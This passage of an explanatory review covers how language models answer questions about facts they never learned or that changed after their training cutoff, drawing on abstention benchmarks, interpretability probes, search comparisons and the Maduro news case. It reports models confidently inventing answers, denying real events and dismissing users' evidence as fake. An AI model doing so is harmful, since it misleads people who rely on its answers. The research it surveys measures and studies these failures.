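Two models released in 2026 also rarely acknowledged the gap. With thinking off, Gemma 4 31B did so 6.0% of the time and Qwen3.5 27B 2.3%. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, did so 43.0% of the time. In tests where the models could also consult an old copy of the wiki, Thakur and colleagues found no significant relationship between acknowledging a gap and either model size or release date.

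### When a model denies that something happened

Denying that copper horse armour exists is a different error from inventing a detail about it. The denial was true when developers gathered the training data for many of these models, so it resembles a stale answer, but the model probably did not learn it from a statement in that data. It inferred that the item did not exist because nothing mentioned it, which is unsafe in a game that keeps changing.

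A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would be correct about invented items, so it would score perfectly in Jung and Gonen's test, but it would score badly in Thakur and colleagues'. Models may be unable to tell from a name alone whether an item is made up or was added last month. In either case, they can accurately reply that they have no record of it.

The Minecraft prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether such a reminder would reduce denials. Answers about recent events can also be difficult to score. In an example from Pęzik and colleagues, a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died in March 2025, but the automatic grader might score the reply highly because it is reasonable given the model's training data.

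Denials can mislead people about serious events. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a *Wired* journalist that the capture had not happened. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the chatbot Perplexity also suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. These products can search the web, so their answers do not necessarily reflect only what their models had learned.

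Models also have more trouble rejecting false text about events after their cutoff. Lai and Huang gave models short passages containing a false answer and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events. The two sets contain different questions, but the size of the gap suggests that the model often rejected the false answer when it had its own answer. An answer taken from a false passage is wrong, but it is not a confabulation, because it is based on the prompt.

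### Private facts

Private facts are difficult to test because a public benchmark has to publish its answers, and later models may train on them. Researchers can use invented records instead. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a collection of documents about a simulated world. Models received the documents along with questions, some of which the documents did not answer. GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of the answerable questions and invented answers to 2.1% of the unanswerable ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 86.3% and 38.8%.

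GLM-4.5's result shows that a model can find almost all the facts it has been given while rarely inventing answers. But this tests reading, since the model can check whether the documents contain a fact. It cannot search its training data in the same way when someone asks for a private person's birthday.

### Reasoning training and the habit of answering

Training a model to reason can make it more likely to answer a question that has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some ask about facts that changed after the cutoff, and others contain false premises, leave out necessary details or ask for an opinion. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training reduced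 abstention by 24% on average.

The average covers many questions that have nothing to do with facts the models lack. Some are maths problems from which the researchers removed essential information. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem. Their thinking sometimes expressed uncertainty that their final answers omitted. The result is therefore evidence of how readily the models answer, but weak evidence of what they know.

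Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of post-training. The first two stages, training on example replies and on people's preferences, generally improved abstention. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced it. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite answers makes models worse at handling questions that have none. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, but they did not test a version of the last stage that rewarded abstention.

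Giving a model more time to think is different from training it to reason. Thakur and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in the same models. The table gives the share of questions about new Minecraft content on which some of these models, with no documents to consult, acknowledged a gap in their knowledge.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0% | 11.4% |
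| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 41.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 0.5% |

With thinking, eight of the 13 models admitted significantly less often that they did not know about an item, and none admitted it more often. When they stopped abstaining, they most often denied that the item existed rather than inventing details about it. Counting these denials as abstentions changed the conclusion about thinking. A model may recall the items it knows while thinking, not find the new one among them, and conclude that it does not exist.

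Other results are less consistent. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 think for longer, accuracy rose while abstention stayed the same or fell, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In Jung and Gonen's test, GPT-OSS 20B invented fewer answers at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. For questions about the meaning of invented terms, the rate fell from 55% to 41%. These figures exclude responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which were more common at higher reasoning levels.

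Instructions can partly offset models' habit of answering when they should abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing situations in which a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain.

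## What happens inside the model when a fact is unknown or out of date

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, can study how it arrives at an answer. If missing and outdated facts produced different patterns in the activations, a tester could tell them apart even when the model answers "Jansen" in both cases. There is good evidence that activations indicate whether a name is familiar to the model, but much weaker evidence that they indicate whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff.

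### Reading and changing activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe tests for a chosen property by taking a weighted sum of these activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds properties nobody has specified in advance. It learns to rebuild the activations from a few directions, or features, out of a very large set. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

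A probe may find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the activations directly. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations during a run.

Researchers usually report how well a probe works as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property the probe is meant to detect gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Suppose a probe for outdated answers gives two outdated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The outdated answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how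 common the property is, so when the property is rare, most of the examples flagged by a probe with a good AUROC can still be false alarms.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group of names but rarely on the other.

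The best features worked for all four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while a feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The feature for unknown names was also active more often on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff. It therefore responds to both new and obscure names, and its activity doesn't show which kind a name is.

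The researchers then steered the chat version of this model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question, while strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often than without steering. Steering changed the model's readiness to answer without changing its stored facts. It declined to answer about a well-known basketball player when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, and it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when they strengthened the known-name feature.

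These interventions were about twice as large as the activations, so they may have had effects that the features never have in ordinary use. A better test was to change the model's parameters so that no layer could produce the unknown-name direction. The model then declined much less often, which suggests that it normally relies on this direction to decline. The steering effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

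The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that already existed.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the signal affects recall. The parts of the attention mechanism that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt focused less on unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them focus less on known names too. This could contribute to recall failure when a model has stored facts about a name but the name does not register as familiar. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers counted a name as unknown both when the model had never stored the facts and when it had stored them but failed to recall them.

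The signal does not make a model's statements about its own knowledge reliable. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In an older Gemma chat model, they found another feature that was active before many wrong answers and separated them from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model had answered every question in the comparison of right and wrong answers, so some sign of uncertainty was present even when it did not decline.

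### Declining by default

In research introduced in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit (a group of features that influence one another) leads the model to decline to answer. According to an explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, questions about something the model knows activate features that inhibit this circuit, so the model can answer.

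The researchers tested this with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about him until the researchers activated signals of familiarity, and then it began to invent an answer. As in the Wilson Brown experiment, this gave the model no information about the person.

The same thing might happen without any intervention. VentureBeat reports that hallucinations can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge needed to answer. Suppose the training data contain many match reports that name a club's coach, but none that give his birthplace. His name might be familiar enough to switch off the default, so that the model answers with a typical birthplace for a coach in that country.

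If this explanation is right, adding a little text about a subject could increase confabulation, because the model would come to recognize the name before it learned the facts people ask about. The experiment with Michael Batkin shows that familiarity can cause a model to invent facts, but it doesn't measure how often half-familiar names have this effect in ordinary use. The explanation also has to account for why some models in Jung and Gonen's test readily defined wholly invented terms. The real words in those terms may have made them seem familiar.

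A familiar name does not guarantee an accurate answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up that tests other languages, describes an Arabic prompt about the Eiffel Tower that the model confidently completed with "Dubai". Steering still worked on this prompt, even though the recalled fact was wrong.

### When a wrong answer looks like a right one

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined how recall relates to truth. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". When a completion was wrong, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed.

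If blocking the name caused a large change, the answer depended on what the model associated with that name. For example, a model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because so many texts mention Obama and Chicago together. The researchers call this kind of error an associated hallucination. If the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and answers "Portland", blocking her name should change little, and the error is an unassociated hallucination. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

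They then tested how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
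| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five signals worked well for unassociated errors and poorly for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Page views, which contain no information from inside the model, identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, so much of what the probes detected may have been how well known the subject was.

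Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors, so even for popular subjects, most errors were the kind that probes detect well.

The same difference limits how well a model can be trained to abstain. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts that it had completed correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the prompts that had led to such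 errors.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers labelled them. They counted an error as associated only if blocking attention to the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, so the two groups were bound to look alike in that respect. Interventions on other activations gave similar results, which makes the finding more convincing, but it comes from short completions by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

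An outdated answer should resemble an associated error, because a model that names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania is recalling a real connection between the two. Cheang and colleagues did not separate facts that change over time from other facts, so testing this prediction requires experiments with dated facts.

### Looking for a change the model never saw

Elbadry and colleagues argue that activations do contain a separate signal for facts that have changed since a model's cutoff, which they call temporal drift. Using Wikidata's lists of holders, they sorted the answers into five main states:

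| State | Did the post change hands after the cutoff? | Answer | Example from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct holder | Carney as chair of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Former holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Holder who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique |
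| Obsolete-current | Yes | Holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Name not on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, instead of Jelavić |

Anachronism, stale-recall and obsolete-current answers are all stale in the broader sense that they name someone who once held the post. In the stale-recall example, the answer was already out of date at the model's cutoff, so the later change cannot be the only reason for the error.

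The researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether someone new had taken the post after the cutoff, using activations from the point where the model begins its answer. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across the six models. Methods based on uncertainty or likely correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

This result is surprising because the text a model learned from cannot record a change that had not yet happened. If a club unexpectedly sacked its coach in 2023, nothing in a corpus from 2022 could distinguish that club from a similar one that kept its coach. A probe can do better than chance only by using clues about how likely a change is, or because the training data included text from after the model's reported cutoff. Football coaches change more often than company owners, for example, and elections follow a schedule. The probe might therefore estimate how likely a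 fact is to have changed without detecting that it did. That estimate could still be useful as a warning that an answer may be out of date.

The probe could also have used the year in the question as a clue. Every question named a year, and only questions about years after a model's cutoff could involve a change the model had missed. Elbadry and colleagues controlled for this by training and testing the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.07. The figures of 0.83 to 0.95 were measured with this control.

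However, even with this control, the year still helps to predict the answer. Llama-2's cutoff was September 2022 and the questions ran to 2026, and a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. This might partly explain why the AUROC was highest for Llama-2, at 0.95, and lowest for the three models with cutoffs in June 2024, at 0.83 to 0.85. A classifier that used only the year and the type of post would show how much these clues contribute, but the comparison did not include one.

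The failure of the other methods is not very surprising, because a measure of uncertainty is not designed to predict whether a post has a new holder. Llama-2 also gave many wrong names for posts that had not changed since its cutoff, so it could be uncertain whether or not the holder had changed.

The researchers also report that the drift probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and that removing those two directions hardly affected the probe. They take this as evidence that drift is an independent property. But perpendicular directions are weak evidence that two properties are unrelated, because the correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular to each other even though their scores were clearly correlated.

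### The same question, two cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the probe's score reflected the model's knowledge or only the question by giving identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. They asked about positions whose holder had changed between the two cutoffs, so only the model with the earlier cutoff had missed the change. Across the twelve pairs, that model received the higher probe score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. Because the questions were the same, they conclude that the probe reads each model's internal knowledge.

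Both models were given the same questions, but each had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Even if both probes used only the year, Llama-2's could learn to give questions about 2024 a high score while Gemma-2-9B's learned to give them a low one. That would produce the researchers' result without either probe detecting anything about a particular post.

Adding posts whose holders had not changed, while keeping the year the same, would help show whether the probe detects missed changes. If it does, it should give the earlier model higher scores on the changed posts than on the unchanged ones. Questions used to train a probe also need to be kept out of the test. One comparison used 985 questions, but the researchers reserved only a fifth of the full set, about 700, for testing, so some of the 985 had probably been used to train a probe.

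In all six models, the probe gave higher scores to stale-recall answers than to anachronisms. The model names a former holder in both cases, so the probe was not just detecting former holders. But the two kinds of answer also differed in whether the post had changed after the cutoff, so any clue that helps to predict a change could still contribute to the difference in scores.

Elbadry and colleagues used steering to test whether the models use a drift signal, and found little sign that they do. They calculated a direction from the difference between stale-recall and stable-correct answers. Removing it changed none of 300 Llama-2 answers. Adding it made the outdated name less likely in all five models, but in most of them it also made the model's own answer less likely when that answer was correct or invented. The researchers therefore interpret the direction as reflecting competition between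 possible holders, not staleness specifically.

### Telling outdated names from invented ones

A second probe separated stale-recall answers from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This distinction could be useful because an outdated answer needs to be corrected with newer information, while an invented one may mean the model never learned much about the subject.

But the labels depend on whether the model's own answer matches a former holder. A model is more likely to remember a former coach of PSG than one of NK Lokomotiva, so the stale answers should mostly concern better-known subjects. The probe could therefore separate the two groups by how familiar the subject is to the model. Ferrando and colleagues found that this familiarity can be detected in activations, but they did not consider whether a fact had changed.

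The models' uncertainty is consistent with this. Their average output entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulations. Cheang and colleagues similarly found that models spread their probability over more possible answers when they made unassociated errors. But entropy alone is a poor filter for individual answers. At the threshold Elbadry and colleagues chose, it missed 55% of stale-recall answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

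Page views would provide a simple check, as they did for Cheang and colleagues. If page views separated stale answers from confabulations nearly as well as the probe, familiarity would explain most of the result. Researchers could also compare subjects that are equally well known. Larger samples would help, since Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 stale-recall answers, and a fifth of those is about four.

Even if the probe detects only familiarity, it could help identify invented answers, but it would not show that a model represents its outdated answers as outdated.

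### When the newer name is already stored

Hossain and colleagues studied a different problem, temporal conflict, in which a model has stored both names but gives the older one unless the question includes a date. In this case the activations could plausibly contain the relevant information, because the model was exposed to the newer fact.

The researchers ran each question with and without a date. They copied the activations at the end of the dated question into the undated run, one layer at a time. Copying at the most effective layer made the newer name more likely than the older one in 72% to 85% of conflicts. They also tried steering with the average difference between the two runs, and compared it with steering in a random direction of the same size. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe for identifying conflicts from the undated question.

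| Model | Reversed by patching | Reversed by steering | Reversed by a random direction | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 72% | 52% | 26% | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 62% | 18% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 24% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 38% | 31% | 0.60 |

The patching result shows that the effect of the date reaches the end of the prompt, but not where the preference is stored. Patching worked best in layers near the end of the network, especially in Mistral and Llama. By that stage the activations largely determine the next token, so copying them comes close to copying the answer. The researchers had also selected cases in which the date reversed the preference.

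Steering is better evidence that a particular direction matters, at least in the Qwen models, where it reversed two to three and a half times as many preferences as steering in a random direction. The difference was much smaller in Mistral and Llama. Random directions reversed 18% to 31% of preferences, which suggests that many of the preferences were weak to begin with.

In a separate test on held-out subjects, the researchers applied the same steering to questions without a conflict, and it changed the preferred answer in 15% to 21% of them. A system would therefore need to identify conflicts before steering, and the probe could not do this reliably. With Mistral, the probe flagged 146 of 1,337 test questions, but only 16 of those were real conflicts, and it missed another 55.

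An earlier version of the detection test produced AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69 because questions about the same subject could appear in both the training and test data. Separating the subjects lowered the AUROC for every model and reduced it to chance for the smallest model. A probe can therefore appear to detect a conflict when it has partly learned to recognise particular subjects.

Probes could detect changes a model never saw much better than conflicts between names it has stored, and the extra clues in the drift task may explain why. Elbadry and colleagues mixed posts that had changed hands with posts that had not, and their questions named a year, so a probe could use the year and how often such posts change. In Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, every post had changed hands and the questions given to the probe contained no date, so a probe could gain much less from these clues.

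The probes also used activations from different points in the text. The drift probe used the start of the model's answer, where the activations already contain information about the name given, while the conflict probe used the end of the question. The AUROCs therefore do not show that models represent missed changes more clearly than stored conflicts. A fairer comparison would train both probes on the same models and at the same point, using undated questions about posts matched for fame and for how often their holders change.

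## Deployed systems with and without search

Many chatbots can search the web and add the text they find to the prompt. Testers who can switch this feature on and off can use it to study the causes of errors in finished products. The model has the same parameters either way, so if it answers the same questions better with search, the search results must have helped.

### Why a better score does not identify the cause

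Suppose a chatbot without search names the wrong coach for 30 football clubs, and search corrects 24 of these answers. A page that names the coach corrects the answer whether the model never learned the name, learned an outdated one or failed to recall the right one, so the 24 errors could have had any mix of these causes.

A cue that leaves out the answer is more informative. If adding "As of October 2026" to the question corrects ten of the answers, the model had probably stored most of those names, just as some models had stored Vietnam's new provinces in Phan and Nguyen's tests. Thinking can also help a model recall stored facts, so a tester could try a date first, then thinking, then search. Errors that only search corrects are the most likely to come from missing information, although another cue might have elicited the fact.

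In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) at Google compare Gemini models of the time with and without search on the same questions. The questions are about obscure subjects and take two steps to answer. One asks when the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to a drug identified only by its database number. The models answered 30% of the questions correctly without search and 38% with it. Poor pages may explain only some of the remaining failures, because a system has to identify the drug before it can look for the date, and it can go wrong at either step.

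FACTS also has one test of factual recall without search and another in which models can search. The table gives percentages for some models from 2025. The percentage of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Recall test: right | Recall test: wrong | Recall test: abstained | Search test: right | Search test: wrong | Search test: abstained |
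|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 22.5 |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of search. For the recall test, the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed. For the search test, they dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They did not try to limit the search test to facts missing from the training data, because models have different training data and cutoffs.

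GPT-5 mini's results illustrate why a study of confabulation has to count abstentions separately from wrong answers. In the recall test, it answered 16% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, and declined the other 68%. If search let it answer every question correctly, its accuracy would rise by 84 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers would fall by only 16.

### How often current models guess

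Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured knowledge and guessing separately. They asked models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. The researchers counted correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*), and calculated two scores:

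index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right. A model that answers almost every question correctly can therefore have a high hallucination rate while making few errors.

Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so events after the cutoff can explain few of the errors. Most errors probably concern facts the models never learned or could not recall, but the scores do not separate these two causes.

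Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and keeps the benchmark's results up to date. The benchmark's October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions.

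Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *x*%, then *x* − 0.11 × (100 − *x*) = 54, so *x* is about 59. The two models' approximate results per 100 questions are shown below. Gemini's figures do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Result | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
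| Abstained or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude answered about nine more questions correctly than Gemini, so it could draw on more facts. But when Claude could not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, while Gemini usually abstained or gave a partly correct answer. Claude scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, the two tie at a penalty of about half a point per wrong answer, and Gemini scores higher at a penalty of one point. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

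A low hallucination rate is also not enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its index was not among the three highest. Its index was therefore at most 46, which means that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on at least about half.

Models can also make fewer errors without becoming more willing to abstain. In 2025, GPT-5 was right on 39% of the original questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. According to BB.LV's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right on 57% and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That means it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors because it got more questions right, although it was slightly more likely to guess when it did not know the answer.

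OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better on both measures. In early September 2026, before the benchmark changed, it had the highest index in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 44. Its accuracy was not among the three highest and so was at most about 65%, which implies a hallucination rate of at most about 60%.

By contrast, the rate rose among Claude models. BB.LV gives a rate of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, while Fable 5.1's September scores, with 67% accuracy and an index of 43, imply a rate of about 73%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but was much less likely to abstain when it lacked the knowledge to answer.

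Anthropic's own tests also found frequent guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, describes the system card in which Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Without search, the model answered 60.1% of Anthropic's 100Q-Hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It answered the other 27% incorrectly, which is about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right.

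These scores do not apply to chatbots that can search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which has 1,000 questions, also excludes tools. FACTS tests models both with and without search. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both tests, with 78.93% accuracy on recall and 85.56% on search. Even this model answered wrongly or abstained on about one in seven search questions.

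### What search leaves unrepaired

A chatbot with search can still give a wrong answer if it does not search, if the search finds no useful page or only an old one, or if the model does not use a good page that was found. A tester who can see the search queries and the retrieved pages can tell these failures apart.

Rare subjects remain difficult because there may be few good pages about them. Some questions in the FACTS search test come from people who were told to choose information that a search would not find in one step. Searching more often does not guarantee a better result. In the 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and answered 83.8% correctly, while OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 4.7 and answered 66.2% correctly. All the models used the same search engine, so what they searched for and how they used the results must explain much of the gap.

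Old pages can also mislead a model. A search for a club's coach might rank a detailed profile of the former coach above a short announcement of the new one. The FACTS search test is a poor measure of this problem because it includes only questions whose answers human raters did not expect to change within five years. A system that could not tell old pages from new ones could still do well on it.

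A system can also fail to detect that a question needs current information. CJR explains that chatbots do not search for every question because search takes time and computing power. Automated routing determines when they search, and companies do not disclose how it works. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that misjudge their own knowledge may fail to use tools when they need them, but they did not test this. In the closest measurement, Phan and Nguyen found that five of six models never used an optional tool for checking the date.

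Even when a search returns the right page, the model may give the answer it learned in training. In Lai and Huang's tests, GPT-5.1 often did not follow false passages about events before its training cutoff. The same tendency could lead a model to repeat an outdated answer when a correct page contradicts it. All the passages were false, so the tests did not measure how often models fail to follow true ones.

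### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, ChatGPT denied it when *Wired* asked. According to CJR, the version that *Wired* tested had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its model could not have learned about the raid in training. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search rather than outdated training data.

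The cutoff explains why the model had no information about the raid, and a failure to search would explain why the product did not find any. Neither explains why ChatGPT denied that the raid had happened instead of replying that it had no record of it.

The Tow Center's retest is also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. By 5 January many more pages described the raid, and OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's settings or instructions. Asking the question repeatedly on the day of the raid, with search forced on in half of the conversations and off in the others, would have been a stronger test.

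Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that ChatGPT denied that the attack had happened for much of the first day and began to give correct answers about 24 hours later. This timing fits the Tow Center's explanation, but it also fits a delay before useful pages appeared in the search results. Forum users said that ChatGPT dismissed their screenshots of the news as fake or sensational. If these accounts are accurate, the model rejected newer information that was already in the conversation, so starting a search might not have corrected it.

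The chatbot Perplexity appears to have failed for a different reason. Its reply correctly described Maduro as president "as of late 2025" but rejected the premise that he had been captured. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud. CJR explains that the system may then have used less computing power on the question and relied on old information. If so, both the fraud flag and the gap in the model's knowledge contributed to the wrong answer.

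### What journalists found in news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, conducted a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses from AI assistants to questions about the news. According to EBU's announcement of the results (2025), 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study.

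Many of these problems were not confabulations. A response that states a fact correctly but credits it to the wrong news organisation, for example, would count as having a sourcing problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of its sourcing, so this figure is not the share of its answers that contained invented facts. The 20% with major accuracy problems is closer to the share of unsupported answers, but it combines invented details with outdated information, without a separate rate for either.

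The Express Tribune (2025) reports that, in one of the study's examples, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death. News of his death was widely available online by then, so missing pages are an unlikely explanation for this stale answer. ChatGPT either did not search, found only old pages, or found newer ones but did not use them.

In another example, Gemini incorrectly described changes to a law on disposable vapes. The cause is much less clear, because Gemini could have relied on an earlier version of the law, misread a current page or invented the details.
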